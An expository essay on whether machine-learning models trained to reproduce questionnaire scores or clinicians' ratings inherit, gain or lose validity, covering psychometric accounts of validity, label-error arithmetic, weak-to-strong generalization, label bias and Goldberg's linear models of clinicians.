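# What validity a model inherits when it is trained to imitate a measurement instrument

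## What it means for a model to imitate a measuring instrument

Many machine-learning models reproduce the scores of an older measuring procedure. Their developers collect cases that a clinician has diagnosed, a teacher has marked or a respondent has described on a questionnaire. They then train a model to predict the diagnosis, mark or score from other material, such as medical records, essays or workplace messages. The model often costs less to run than the procedure it copies, but the usual tests of accuracy do not show whether it measures the underlying quality better, equally well or worse.

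Employee engagement is commonly measured with the Utrecht Work Engagement Scale, a questionnaire of 17 items on vigour, dedication and absorption in one's work. Employees answer each item on a scale from 0 to 6, so totals run from 0 to 102. Because the questionnaire takes time to fill in, a company might prefer a running estimate from email. It could ask some of its staff to complete the questionnaire, train a model to predict their totals from features of their email (how much they write, to whom, at what hours and in what tone), and then apply the model to everyone else. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* (2026), a philosophical article about inferring human attributes from digital records, works through a case of this kind. Its central observation is that the training data contain questionnaire scores but not engagement itself, so a highly engaged employee who scores 40 enters the training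 set as a 40.

Real systems follow the same pattern. *E-mail communication patterns and job burnout* (Estévez-Mujica and Quintane, 2018) analysed 52,190 emails among 57 employees of a research company, without reading their content. Email patterns explained up to 34% of the variance in burnout questionnaire scores and up to 19% of the variance in disengagement, one of the questionnaire's two dimensions. *Estimating work engagement from online chat tools* (Tanaka, Yamada and colleagues, 2024) predicted Utrecht totals from the network of who writes to whom on Slack. Predicted and actual totals correlated at 0.60 in one department of a Japanese telecoms company, 0.54 in another, and −0.02 in a group of 19 people from several firms.

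*Using Organizational Social Networks to Predict Employee Engagement* (Guha, Muller and colleagues, 2016) used records of some 200,000 employees at IBM. It counted a person as engaged if their mean answer to three survey questions, on pride, satisfaction and willingness to recommend the company, was at least 4. Both the IBM and the Slack researchers call their survey results "ground truth", but the two surveys contain different questions, so a model of each could predict its own survey accurately and still disagree with the other about the same employee.

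### Terms

The *construct* is the quality one wants to measure, such as engagement, depression or writing ability, none of which can be observed directly. The *instrument* is the existing procedure whose scores serve as training labels, such as the Utrecht questionnaire. An *imitating model* reproduces the instrument's scores from some input, as the Slack model does from message networks. *Fidelity* is how closely the model's scores match the instrument's, as measured by the correlation of 0.60.

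Instruments make random and systematic errors, and a model trained to imitate an instrument can learn only the errors that its input predicts. *Random error* changes from one measurement to the next, and nothing in the input predicts it. For example, an employee who slept badly might tick 3 on a questionnaire but tick 4 a week later. *Systematic error* recurs, and something in the input may predict it. Employees who always present themselves favourably will score too high every time, and the same habit may give their emails a cheerful tone. A model that predicts scores from emails can then learn to give cheerful writers the same inflated scores.

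*Reliability* is the share of the variance in an instrument's scores that would recur if the same people took the measurement again. If a department fills in the questionnaire twice within two weeks and the ranking of its members hardly changes, reliability is high. Systematic error also recurs and so raises reliability, which makes high reliability alone weak evidence of validity. The textbook chapter *Validity in Psychological Tests* calls reliability necessary but not sufficient for validity.

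*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports that language models scored separate symptoms of depression very consistently with one another, with a median Cronbach's alpha (a standard index of internal consistency) of 0.91. Across raters, this consistency had practically no relation to validity (a rank correlation of 0.02), because a model can base all its symptom scores on one overall impression, whether or not that impression is right. How stable the ratings stayed when the prompt was reworded was a better indicator of validity, with a correlation of 0.71.

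An *outside criterion* is evidence about the construct gathered independently of the instrument, such as an interviewer's detailed assessment of an employee, made without seeing the employee's questionnaire. A score's *validity coefficient* is its correlation with the construct, or with a criterion that stands for the construct. For example, if questionnaire totals correlate at 0.5 with the interviewer's assessments, their validity coefficient against that criterion is 0.5.

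Two patterns of correlation count as evidence of validity. A score has *convergent validity* if it correlates strongly with other credible measures of the same construct, so an engagement score should correlate with the interviewer's assessment. A score has *discriminant validity* if it does not capture constructs it should leave out. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) gives the example of a tool for diagnosing depression that in fact picks out people with anxiety or chronic pain, who may need different treatment.

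Fidelity is how closely a model matches the instrument it imitates, and validity is how well the model or the instrument measures the construct. A model can therefore be high in one and low in the other.

### Three accounts of validity

What a model could inherit depends on what validity is, and psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, have disagreed about that for a century.

*Validity in Psychological Tests* dates the criterion account of validity to the decades between 1950 and 1970. On this account, a test is valid to the extent that it predicts some relevant behaviour, regardless of why it does so. Validity is therefore measured as a correlation with an outside criterion, and a model inherits the instrument's validity to the extent that it preserves that correlation. How much it preserves depends on how the model's errors are related to the instrument's, and the account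 allows the model to correlate more strongly with the same criterion than the instrument does.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane redefined validity as a property of how people interpret and use a test's scores, rather than of the test itself. *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (Messick, 1990) defines it as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on a score. In Kane's version, the user sets out the steps from score to conclusion as an argument and then tests each step. US professional testing standards now define validity in a similar way (Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*).

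On this argument account, a model inherits no validity automatically, and its user has to make the case again. Some premises carry over from the questionnaire, such as the decision that engagement consists of vigour, dedication and absorption, but others do not. Evidence that respondents understand the questions as intended supports the questionnaire, but it is irrelevant to a model that scores the mail of people who answer no questions. The use also changes. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* points out that employees who know software is scoring their messages may avoid criticism or move to another channel. The mail then no longer means what it meant when the developers trained the model.

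*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a simpler and stricter account, in which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Under this account, an imitating model inherits validity only if a causal path runs from the attribute, through the input, to the model's output.

Many useful predictors fail that condition. The typical engaged employee in the IBM data had joined one to three years earlier and been promoted within the past year. A promotion may well raise engagement, but a change in engagement today does not change the date of the last promotion, so a score computed from that date forecasts the survey answer without measuring engagement in Borsboom's sense. Tanaka and colleagues chose network features for the Slack model because they hypothesized that engagement spreads between colleagues,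 which raises the same doubt. The direction of influence varies by field. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Ground(less) Truth* that in medicine the target can produce the inputs, as when a disease leaves traces in a patient's history. On the causal account, one model could therefore be a measurement and another a forecast even if their correlations were identical.

### Better, equal or only worse

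The argument that a model can measure better than the instrument it imitates depends on random error. Nothing in the input predicts this error, so a model with enough training data cannot reproduce it. The model predicts something close to the average score of people with similar mail, and an average contains less random error than one person's answers on one day. But averaging also removes real differences between these people.

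The best reason to think that a model matches its instrument is that their scores are similar. If fidelity is very high, the two sets of scores are almost identical, so they must relate to any outside criterion in almost the same way. Such a model is a version of the instrument that takes less work to use. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* accepts this role as legitimate and cites a model that assigns organisations to the culture types of an established questionnaire. This model saves respondents and analysts work, while the questionnaire continues to define the types.

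The pessimistic view is that a model trained to reproduce an engagement questionnaire's scores from email can only be less valid than the questionnaire. Email omits much that bears on engagement, so the model loses some of what the questionnaire measured. It also reproduces any systematic error in the questionnaire that email predicts, and on this view nothing offsets either problem.

A related argument is that a model's output depends on its labels for its meaning, however rich its input. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* calls the result the *invasive proxy paradox*, where a proxy is a measurable stand-in for a construct. Vendors or researchers present a method as a more objective substitute for self-report because it uses records of behaviour. The method needs access to far more of a person's life than a questionnaire does, including conflicts, health and the messages of colleagues who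 did not consent. Yet the only reason to read its output as a level of *engagement* is that the developers trained it on a self-report of engagement. That self-report still determines what the score means after employees stop filling it in. If they shaded their answers to please management, the model may have learned the correlates of shading. The same dependence arises when the labels are manager ratings or past promotion decisions.

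Other researchers see automated measures as a way to avoid the problems of self-report. In *Lesser of Two Evils*, Fairbairn and Bosch argue for wider use of them, partly because studies that relate several self-reports to one another can produce inflated effects. Estévez-Mujica and Quintane likewise see an advantage in email data, which share no method variance with a questionnaire. This argument is reasonable for raw message counts but weaker for a score whose weights were fitted to questionnaire answers, because the fitting favours any feature that predicts those answers, including features that reflect people's habits of answering.

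The paradox is about where a score gets its meaning, so it doesn't establish the pessimistic answer. A score can get its meaning from noisy labels and still contain less noise than they do. Similarly, a new thermometer calibrated against several hundred hasty readings of a poor one may give steadier readings than the old one, though if the old one always read two degrees high, the new one will too.

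### Why held-out accuracy cannot settle the matter

Developers normally test a model on labelled cases that they kept out of training. This shows whether the model has learned a pattern that extends to new cases or has just memorised the old ones. But the same instrument produced the training labels and the test labels, so both contain the same systematic error, and a model scores higher on the test if it has learned that error.

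Coston describes how an evaluation of this kind can approve an algorithm that predicts the proxy accurately but is invalid for its purpose. At St George's Medical School, an admissions algorithm trained on earlier decisions learned to screen out women and racial minorities. If it had been tested against further decisions by the same selectors, that behaviour would have counted as accuracy. Devereaux's *Success Without Measure* (2026), which discusses attempts to measure the psychology of past people from surviving texts, calls the general fault *endogenous validation*, meaning that the operations that turn texts into scores also determine what counts as success.

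Low agreement between a model and the instrument it imitates doesn't necessarily mean the model is poor, because the instrument itself may be unreliable. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and they disagreed so much that the reliability of a single rating was only 0.138. By the study's estimate, even a perfect model of perceived safety could correlate with a single rating at no more than 0.366. That ceiling rises to 0.780 against the mean of ten ratings and 0.870 against the mean of twenty.

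Random error explains much less in the Slack study. Tanaka and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 for their questionnaire. If that is a fair estimate of its reliability, noise alone would cap the correlation at about 0.93. The model reached 0.60 at best, so it misses a good deal of what is stable in the answers. We cannot tell from the correlation whether the model misses engagement or habits of answering, or which of these it captures. The researchers acknowledge that they assumed the questionnaire was suitable and did not discuss its construct validity. They also propose that their method can replace questionnaires, which they would need evidence beyond this correlation to support.

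The most direct evidence comes from scoring the same people with both the model and the instrument and comparing each set of scores with the same outside criterion. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) shows how to do this with ratings of metaphors. It tested fidelity by measuring how well ratings by GPT models agreed with human ratings. Separately, it reanalyzed experiments that had recorded readers' response times and brain responses, replacing the human ratings with the GPT ratings to see whether they explained those responses equally well. Researchers could test an engagement model in a similar way, using interviewers' assessments as the criterion. If the model agreed with those assessments better than the questionnaire did, that would be evidence that it measures engagement better than the questionnaire it was trained to imitate.

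One criterion is seldom enough. Resignations are easy to count, but people also resign over pay, so a model that predicts resignations well may have learned about pay instead of the intended target. Discriminant tests check for this. Coston's procedure, which applies to models that predict yes-or-no outcomes, compares a model's error in predicting acceptable stand-ins for the target with its error in predicting something it ought not to predict. The model passes only if its error is reliably smaller on every acceptable stand-in. In Coston's admissions example, the test established discriminant validity with respect to gender but not race. A pass rules out only the alternative tested, and a failure is inconclusive. For measures built from text, *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) lists topic, style and length as alternatives to exclude.

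Criteria also contain errors. *The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* cites a comparison of surveys with smartphone records in which the two sources correlated very weakly for several behaviours. Neither could serve as a perfect standard for the other. An imperfect criterion can still distinguish a better score from a worse one, as long as its errors are unrelated to the instrument's. A manager's rating of engagement would fail that condition if the manager had already read the survey results.

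## The arithmetic of inherited error

Each label that an imitating model learns from is a sum of three parts:

Y = T + B + E

Y is the label, T the construct, B the systematic error and E the random error. For the engagement questionnaire, B might come from a habit of answering favourably. The calculations below assume that T, B and E are uncorrelated, so their variances sum to the variance of Y.

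### What training keeps and what it drops

Most models that predict a number learn by minimising the average squared difference between their predictions and the labels. Consider all the employees whose email looks identical to the model. The model has to give them all the same prediction, m. Their average squared error then equals the variance of their labels plus the squared distance between m and their average label. Training cannot change the variance, so the best m is the average label. For any input x, a fully trained model therefore gives:

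prediction at x = average T at x + average B at x + average E at x

The last term is zero, because nothing in the input predicts random error. The middle term is zero only if the input contains no information about the systematic error. Otherwise the model adds the average B to its predictions, which is why the cheerful writers' scores are inflated. Classifiers do the same, because their usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the predicted probabilities match how often each label occurs at x.

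This result assumes plenty of data. With few cases, random errors do not cancel, and a model flexible enough to memorise its training labels will reproduce their errors.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proves the corresponding result for linear regression. If the measurement error is uncorrelated with the predictors and with the true outcome, a regression on the proxy has the same expected coefficients as a regression on the truth. If the error is correlated with a predictor, the coefficients are wrong however large the sample, and the prediction errors are also correlated with that predictor. In one example, a model estimates diabetes risk from survey data that record whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. Diabetics without health insurance are less likely to have a diagnosis, so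 a model trained on diagnoses underestimates the risk of uninsured people.

Random errors in training labels can cancel out, leaving a model more accurate than the labels it learned from. Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, analyse a two-class task in which a fraction of the training labels has been flipped at random. Up to a certain fraction, a model trained on these labels still classifies every case correctly. Above it, the model repeats the flipped labels, but a second model of the same design, trained only on the first model's predicted probabilities, can still recover the correct ones. In one setting that the proof covers, with 40% of labels flipped, the first model is 60% accurate and the second 100%. The proof requires very tidy data, in which the two classes share no features and all training cases within a class are equally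 similar to one another.

Training a second model on the predictions of an identical first one is called *self-distillation*. Das and Sanghavi also tested it on photographs from the Caltech-256 collection, after replacing some of the labels with random wrong ones. With clean labels, the second model was 0.04 percentage points less accurate than the first. It was 2.51 points more accurate when 10% of the labels were wrong, 6.14 points when 30% were wrong and 8.54 points when half were. Das and Sanghavi also derive a tradeoff for linear regression. The more weight the second model gives to the first model's predictions, the less label noise affects it, but the more biased its estimates become.

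In another version of the experiment, the wrong labels came only from the five classes that the model most easily confused with the right one. The second model still gained 5.77 points when half the labels were wrong. But the true class was still the most common label for each kind of picture, because half the labels were right and the wrong ones were spread over five classes. Averaging would not have recovered the right label if every wolf had been labeled "dog".

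### When the model beats the instrument

Suppose first that the instrument has no systematic error, so B is zero. Its reliability is then the variance of T divided by the variance of T + E, and its validity coefficient is the square root of its reliability. If the model's input explains a share r of the variance in T, the model's validity coefficient is √r. The model is therefore more valid than the instrument exactly when

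r > reliability

By this rule, a model can easily be more valid than an unreliable instrument. A single rating in the pedestrian-routing study had a reliability of 0.138, so a model would need to explain only 14% of the variance in perceived safety to be more valid than one rater. It would need to explain about 76% to be more valid than the average of twenty raters.

The engagement questionnaire in the Slack study is much harder to beat, because its reliability was about 0.87. If the questionnaire has no systematic error, B is zero and fidelity equals √(r × reliability). The best observed fidelity of 0.60 then implies that the Slack model explains about 41% of the variance in engagement, so the model is clearly the worse measure.

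The rule compares correlations. Comparing squared errors favours the model more, because its predictions are averages and so lie closer to the overall mean than raw scores do. By that measure, the model beats the raw scores when r exceeds 2 − 1/reliability. At a reliability of 0.75, the threshold is 67%, compared with 75% under the correlation rule. At a reliability of 0.5 it is zero, so a model that gives everyone the same score ties with the instrument although it cannot tell any two people apart. The advantage disappears if one first shrinks the instrument's scores towards their mean by multiplying their deviations from it by the reliability.

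Systematic error changes the comparison. Suppose engagement has a variance of 1, favourable answering 0.25 and random error 0.42. The questionnaire's total variance is then 1.67, its reliability is 1.25/1.67 = 0.75, and its validity coefficient is 1/√1.67 = 0.77.

One imaginary model of this questionnaire, the *network model*, uses records of who writes to whom. It captures 70% of the variance in engagement and none of the variance from the habit of answering favourably. Its predictions have a variance of 0.70, so its fidelity is √(0.70/1.67) = 0.65 and its validity is √0.70 = 0.84. Another, the *tone model*, uses the wording of emails and captures half of the variance in engagement and all of the variance from favourable answering. Its predictions have a variance of 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75, so its fidelity is √(0.75/1.67) = 0.67 and its validity is 0.50/√0.75 = 0.58.

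| Measure | Share of engagement captured | Share of favourable answering captured | Fidelity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 100% | 100% | – | 0.77 |
| Network model | 70% | 0% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Tone model | 50% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Network and tone combined | 70% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Model that captures everything but random error | 100% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.89 |

A developer who tested both models on held-out questionnaires would choose the tone model, because it scores 0.67 and the network model scores 0.65. But the network model measures engagement better than the questionnaire does, and the tone model measures it much worse.

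The more of the systematic error a model captures, the more of the construct it must capture to beat this questionnaire. A model that captures none of the favourable answering must capture 60% of the variance in engagement, while one that captures all of it must capture 79%. If a model captures the same proportion of both, the threshold is again the reliability, 75%.

### What fidelity implies about validity

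Random error in an instrument lowers its correlation with anything else, an effect known as *attenuation*. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman gave a formula for it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Dividing an observed correlation by the square-root term estimates what the correlation would be without random error. A model always gives the same output for the same input, so with the input fixed, only the label's reliability matters. This correction raises the network model's fidelity from 0.65 to 0.75 and the tone model's from 0.67 to 0.77. The tone model still looks better because the formula removes only E and leaves B in what the model is supposed to predict.

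Attenuation is less troublesome when measures are compared against an outside criterion. Suppose interviewers rate the same employees with a reliability of 0.6 and purely random errors. Every correlation with their ratings is then multiplied by √0.6 ≈ 0.77. The network model's validity appears as 0.65 instead of 0.84, and the questionnaire's as 0.60 instead of 0.77. Both figures are too low, but the model still correctly ranks above the questionnaire.

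Without an outside criterion, fidelity puts only loose limits on validity. Let a be the correlation between the model and the instrument, and v the correlation between the instrument and the construct. The correlation between the model and the construct must then lie within

av ± √((1 − a²)(1 − v²))

One can picture each correlation as the cosine of the angle between two arrows. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees, and 0.6 to about 53 degrees. If the model's arrow lies 26 degrees from the instrument's, and the instrument's lies 53 degrees from the construct's, the angle between the model's arrow and the construct's can be anywhere from 27 to 79 degrees. A model with a fidelity of 0.9 to an instrument with a validity of 0.6 can therefore have a validity anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. Even with a fidelity of 0.99, the range is 0.48 to 0.71. In a chain of several proxies, the angles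 can add up at every link.

The model's validity is av, the middle of the range, if its departures from the instrument are unrelated to the construct. Its validity is higher than av if the departures tend towards the construct, and lower if they tend away from it. The lens model equation, which psychologists use to study clinicians' judgements, has the same form.

At lower fidelity, the limits rule out very little. The Slack model's fidelity is 0.60, so the questionnaire would need a validity above 0.8 to rule out the possibility that the model is unrelated to engagement. In the example with the network and tone models, a fidelity of about 0.65 is compatible with any validity from 0.02 to 0.98.

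### Errors that a model cannot represent

A model can also drop errors that are not random. If the instrument is itself a model that makes the same error every time it scores a given case, another model trained on its scores will copy only the errors it can represent. Research on *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a more capable "student" model learns from the labels of a less capable "teacher", has made this precise.

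Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove the central result. They define the *misfit* as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's, and show that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where both errors are average squared distances from the truth. If the teacher's error is 10 and the misfit is 3, for example, the student's error is at most 7. The student therefore improves on its teacher by at least the amount by which it fails to imitate it.

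In the proof, the truth, the teacher and the student are points, and squared error is squared distance. Training moves the student to the point nearest the teacher among those it can reach. If the truth is also reachable, and the reachable points form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its members), the angle at the student between the teacher and the truth is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each. The set is convex in the common case where training adjusts only a model's last, linear layer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. It also relaxes the convexity condition, but the relaxed result has an additional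 error term.

Whether the truth is reachable matters more. In simulations with artificial data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly equalled the misfit. They also tested three datasets of molecular properties, with a large pre-trained model as the student and much smaller ones as teachers. On the dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, for all eight teachers, the student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the simple inequality allows. Their more general theorem permits this because it adds an error term for a truth that the student can only approximate. The inequality was still useful for choosing a teacher, because the student with the lowest predicted error also had the lowest true error.

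When Charikar and colleagues had the better model teach the worse one, misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost instead of gained. The same happened when they pre-trained both models on too little data, because the larger model then learned the poorer representation. The size of a model's disagreement with its instrument therefore does not show whether the model is more or less accurate than the instrument.

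Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, drop the assumption that the student can reach the truth. For a student that fits the nearest function it can represent, they show that

student's error = floor + transmitted error

The floor is the error that would remain if the student learned from perfect labels. The transmitted error is the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent, and the student filters out the rest. The student improves on its teacher only if the error it filters out is larger than the floor.

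Li and Cai's smallest example has two dimensions. The student can represent only one of them, and its error cannot fall below 2. The teachers have an average squared error of 5, with 4 in one dimension and 1 in the other. If the 4 lies in the dimension that the student cannot represent, the student's error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is better than the teachers'. If the 4 lies in the dimension that it can represent, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse. An instrument's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict its imitator's accuracy. In a simulation with many teachers, Li and Cai found a rank correlation of only 0.34 between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student when the teachers' errors had a structure, compared with 0.70 when the errors pointed equally in all directions.

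Collecting more cases without true labels doesn't solve the problem. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same inputs, teachers and students, which differ only in the hidden truth. The misfit between one of the teachers and its student is 1 in both situations, but the student's error is 3 lower than the teacher's in one and 1 higher in the other. Without true labels, any procedure must get at least one of the situations wrong at least half the time. A limited number of true labels can serve as an outside criterion and settle the question, and Li and Cai calculate how many are necessary. Their theory covers only squared error and students that are linear in the labels, and all their experiments use synthetic data.

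Limited training can also filter out some of the teacher's error. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies linear regression in which the teacher and student come from the same class of models, so the student has no advantage in capacity. Whether the student improves on its teacher then depends only on the number of teacher-labelled examples, and it improves only within an intermediate range. More examples let through more of the teacher's error, whereas with purely random error, more labels always help the averaging.

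Filtering cannot restore what the teacher lacks. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds, again for linear regression, that gaps in what a teacher can represent limit how well the student can perform. To agree with the teacher, the student discards information it could have learned. A questionnaire that left out absorption in one's work would limit an email model in a similar way, even if the emails contained good evidence of absorption.

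### Why more input can make a model worse

Developers usually give a model all the data they have, assuming it will ignore whatever is useless. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can make the model less valid when the label is a biased proxy. Suppose the developer of the network model adds the tone of emails to its input, and tone reveals the habit of answering favourably but nothing further about engagement. Fidelity rises from 0.65 to 0.75, so the model does clearly better on held-out questionnaires, but its validity falls from 0.84 to 0.72, which makes it less valid than the questionnaire.

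The main example in the paper is a model that estimates the risk that someone will commit a crime. Its developers can observe only arrests, which depend both on people's behaviour and on how heavily the police patrol their neighbourhood. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences to get the same record there. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future. But they are more likely to be arrested again, so a model that uses neighbourhood as an input gives them a higher risk score. Adding neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

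From this, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a rule for when to leave a feature out of a model whose prediction is linear in that feature. The feature should be excluded if, with the other features held constant, its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs, or if it has no correlation with the true outcome. They also prove that if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, more information generally helps, as the conventional view holds.

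The rule is hard to apply because half of it concerns an outcome nobody has observed. The researchers tested it on 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, but they had to simulate the actual offences. The model without neighbourhood information did better under some assumptions about how neighbourhood relates to crime and worse under others.

A second case, from healthcare, had a measure of the true outcome. Hospitals use predicted medical costs to select patients for extra care, although they want to know patients' medical need. White patients tend to have higher costs than equally sick Black patients because they have better access to care. Researchers trained two models to predict costs, using a synthetic version of real patient records. One used all 150 available predictors, while the other used 128 measures of current health and left out past costs and demographic data. They then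 checked how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The model with fewer predictors found more of these patients, however many places the programme had, and also selected more Black patients.

In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024) examine labels that group membership affects by a route that bypasses the construct, as race affects medical costs through access to care. They conclude that fitting such a label as well as possible for each group, for example with a separate model for each, can introduce unfairness with respect to the true outcome. An audit against the same label would not detect this unfairness.

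Leaving out a feature is a crude remedy because it may also discard useful information. Mikhaeil and colleagues propose keeping the feature and modelling how the label arises from the truth. In the arrest example, their model treats a person's behaviour as unobserved and has separate terms for how behaviour and policing lead to arrests. It predicts behaviour more accurately than a regression that drops the neighbourhood, if the researcher already knows a lot about the measurement process. The data cannot supply all of that knowledge, because several sets of values would explain the same arrests. When the researcher knows little in advance, the method can still show how much the predictions depend on the assumptions.

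### Learning from residuals

Another remedy changes what the teacher contributes. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, consider a teacher that has learned from correct but noisy labels and has a systematic bias of its own, for instance because it smooths out sharp changes. A student trained in the usual way, to match the teacher's predictions, inherits this bias. In their method, the teacher instead estimates the student's *residuals*, which are the differences between the student's predictions and the original labels. The procedure repeats three steps:

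1. Compute the student's residuals on the labelled cases.
2. Fit the teacher to these residuals, and use it to estimate the student's errors on new, unlabelled cases.
3. Correct the student's predictions by the estimated errors, and refit the student.

Suppose the true value is 100 and the teacher always recovers only 80% of whatever it fits. A student that matches the teacher reaches 80 and stays there. A student that starts at zero and learns from residuals also reaches 80 after the first round, but in the second round the teacher recovers 16 of the remaining 20, which moves the student to 96. The third round moves it to 99.2. The error keeps shrinking because the teacher's bias, though unchanged, applies to a smaller remainder each round.

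Yamamoto and Wainwright prove a version of this for kernel ridge regression, a standard smoothing method. In the setting they analyse, as the number of labelled cases grows, the error of a student that matches its teacher stays above a fixed level, while the error of a student that learns from residuals keeps falling at the fastest rate any method could achieve. Simulations with small neural networks gave similar results.

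The method corrects the teacher's errors in reproducing the labels, but not errors in the labels themselves, because it computes the residuals from those labels. If the labels come from a questionnaire that people tend to answer favourably, the student will converge on T + B rather than T over successive rounds. Removing B this way would require computing the residuals from an outside criterion, such as interviewers' assessments of some of the employees.

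## Linear models of clinicians' diagnoses

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a statistical model trained only on a clinician's ratings could judge patients better than the clinician does. In one of his examples, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre rates how likely each caller is to die by suicide. The centre seldom learns what happened to its callers, so it cannot train a model on outcomes. But it could train one on the psychologist's ratings, and the model would leave out the random error that fatigue, boredom and distraction cause. Psychologists call this technique *judgmental bootstrapping*. It is unrelated to the statistical bootstrap, a resampling method.

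### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

To test the idea, Goldberg needed a task with known answers, so he reanalysed data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected from seven American hospitals and clinics. The 861 patients had completed the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that gives each person a profile of 11 scale scores. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis, which involves a loss of contact with reality, or neurosis, which does not. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience to rate every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

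For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the clinician's ratings from the 11 scores. The model's rating of a patient is the sum of the patient's scores, each multiplied by its fitted weight. Goldberg used the diagnoses only as the outside criterion for comparing the clinicians with their models, not to fit the models.

The typical clinician's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical linear model's at 0.31. The model was more valid than the clinician for 25 of the 29 clinicians. The largest gain was 0.07, and no clinician beat their model by more than about 0.01. The task had seemed unsuited to linear models because clinicians believed that psychosis showed itself in configurations of several scales, which a weighted sum cannot represent.

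Goldberg had fitted these models to the same profiles on which he compared them with the clinicians, so he repeated the test on new cases. When he fitted the models to half of the patients and tested them on the other half, 86% were still more accurate than their clinicians. The figure fell to 79% when he fitted them to a seventh of the patients (123) and to 72% when he used a tenth (86). The smallest test used the 200 patients from the hospital sample on which the clinicians were most accurate. All 29 models beat their clinicians when he fitted them to all 200 patients, but only 62% did when he fitted them to 33. That left three patients for each weight, too few for the random errors to cancel.

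Goldberg marks only three of the seven samples as "uncontaminated", presumably because the staff there made the criterion diagnoses without using the MMPI. In those three, the typical model's advantage was 0.02, 0.10 and −0.07. The negative value came from the largest sample. The evidence from a fully independent criterion is therefore more mixed than the overall result.

### The lens model equation

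Goldberg explained the result with the lens model equation, which splits a judge's validity into parts. It compares two regressions on the same *cues*, here the 11 scale scores. One predicts the diagnoses and the other predicts the clinician's ratings. The equation is

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

| Term | Meaning | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Validity of the ratings | 0.28 | 0.35 |
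| G | Correlation between the predictions of the two regressions | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Rₑ | Correlation between the diagnoses and their regression's predictions | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | Correlation between the ratings and their regression's predictions | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | Correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| rₘ | Validity of the model of the ratings | 0.31 | 0.33 |

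G is high if the clinician weights the scales much as the best linear formula for the diagnoses would. Rₛ, the model's fidelity, is high if the clinician's ratings stay close to a weighted sum of the scores. C is above zero if the clinician picks up something true about the patients that no such sum contains.

The model applies its weights with perfect consistency and contains nothing else, so its validity is simply rₘ = G × Rₑ. Subtracting the clinician's validity gives the model's advantage:

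rₘ − rₐ = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The model gains the first part by being consistent and loses the second by discarding the clinician's valid nonlinear judgement. It beats the clinician when the gain is larger than the loss.

For the typical clinician, the gain from consistency is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072, and the loss is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046. The difference is 0.026, close to the 0.028 that Goldberg reports (the inputs are rounded averages over 29 people). C would have to rise from 0.08 to about 0.13 for the typical clinician to match the model.

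The formula also shows that the model's advantage disappears as Rₛ approaches 1, because the clinician's ratings and the model's become the same. If the cues predict the criterion perfectly (Rₑ = 1), the model loses no valid non-linear judgement, so it beats any clinician who has some validity and is less than perfectly consistent.

### Why averaging left nothing to gain

The average of all 29 clinicians' ratings had a validity of 0.35, higher than the typical model's 0.31. A model of this average did slightly worse than the average itself, at 0.33.

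Averaging and modelling both remove random error. A model fits one set of weights to hundreds of ratings, while an average combines many people's ratings of one patient. The rise from 0.28 to 0.35 implies that any two clinicians' ratings correlated at roughly 0.6, so about 40% of the variance in one clinician's ratings was random or peculiar to that clinician. Averaging 29 clinicians' ratings divides that part by 29, leaving it at about 2% of the variance in the average.

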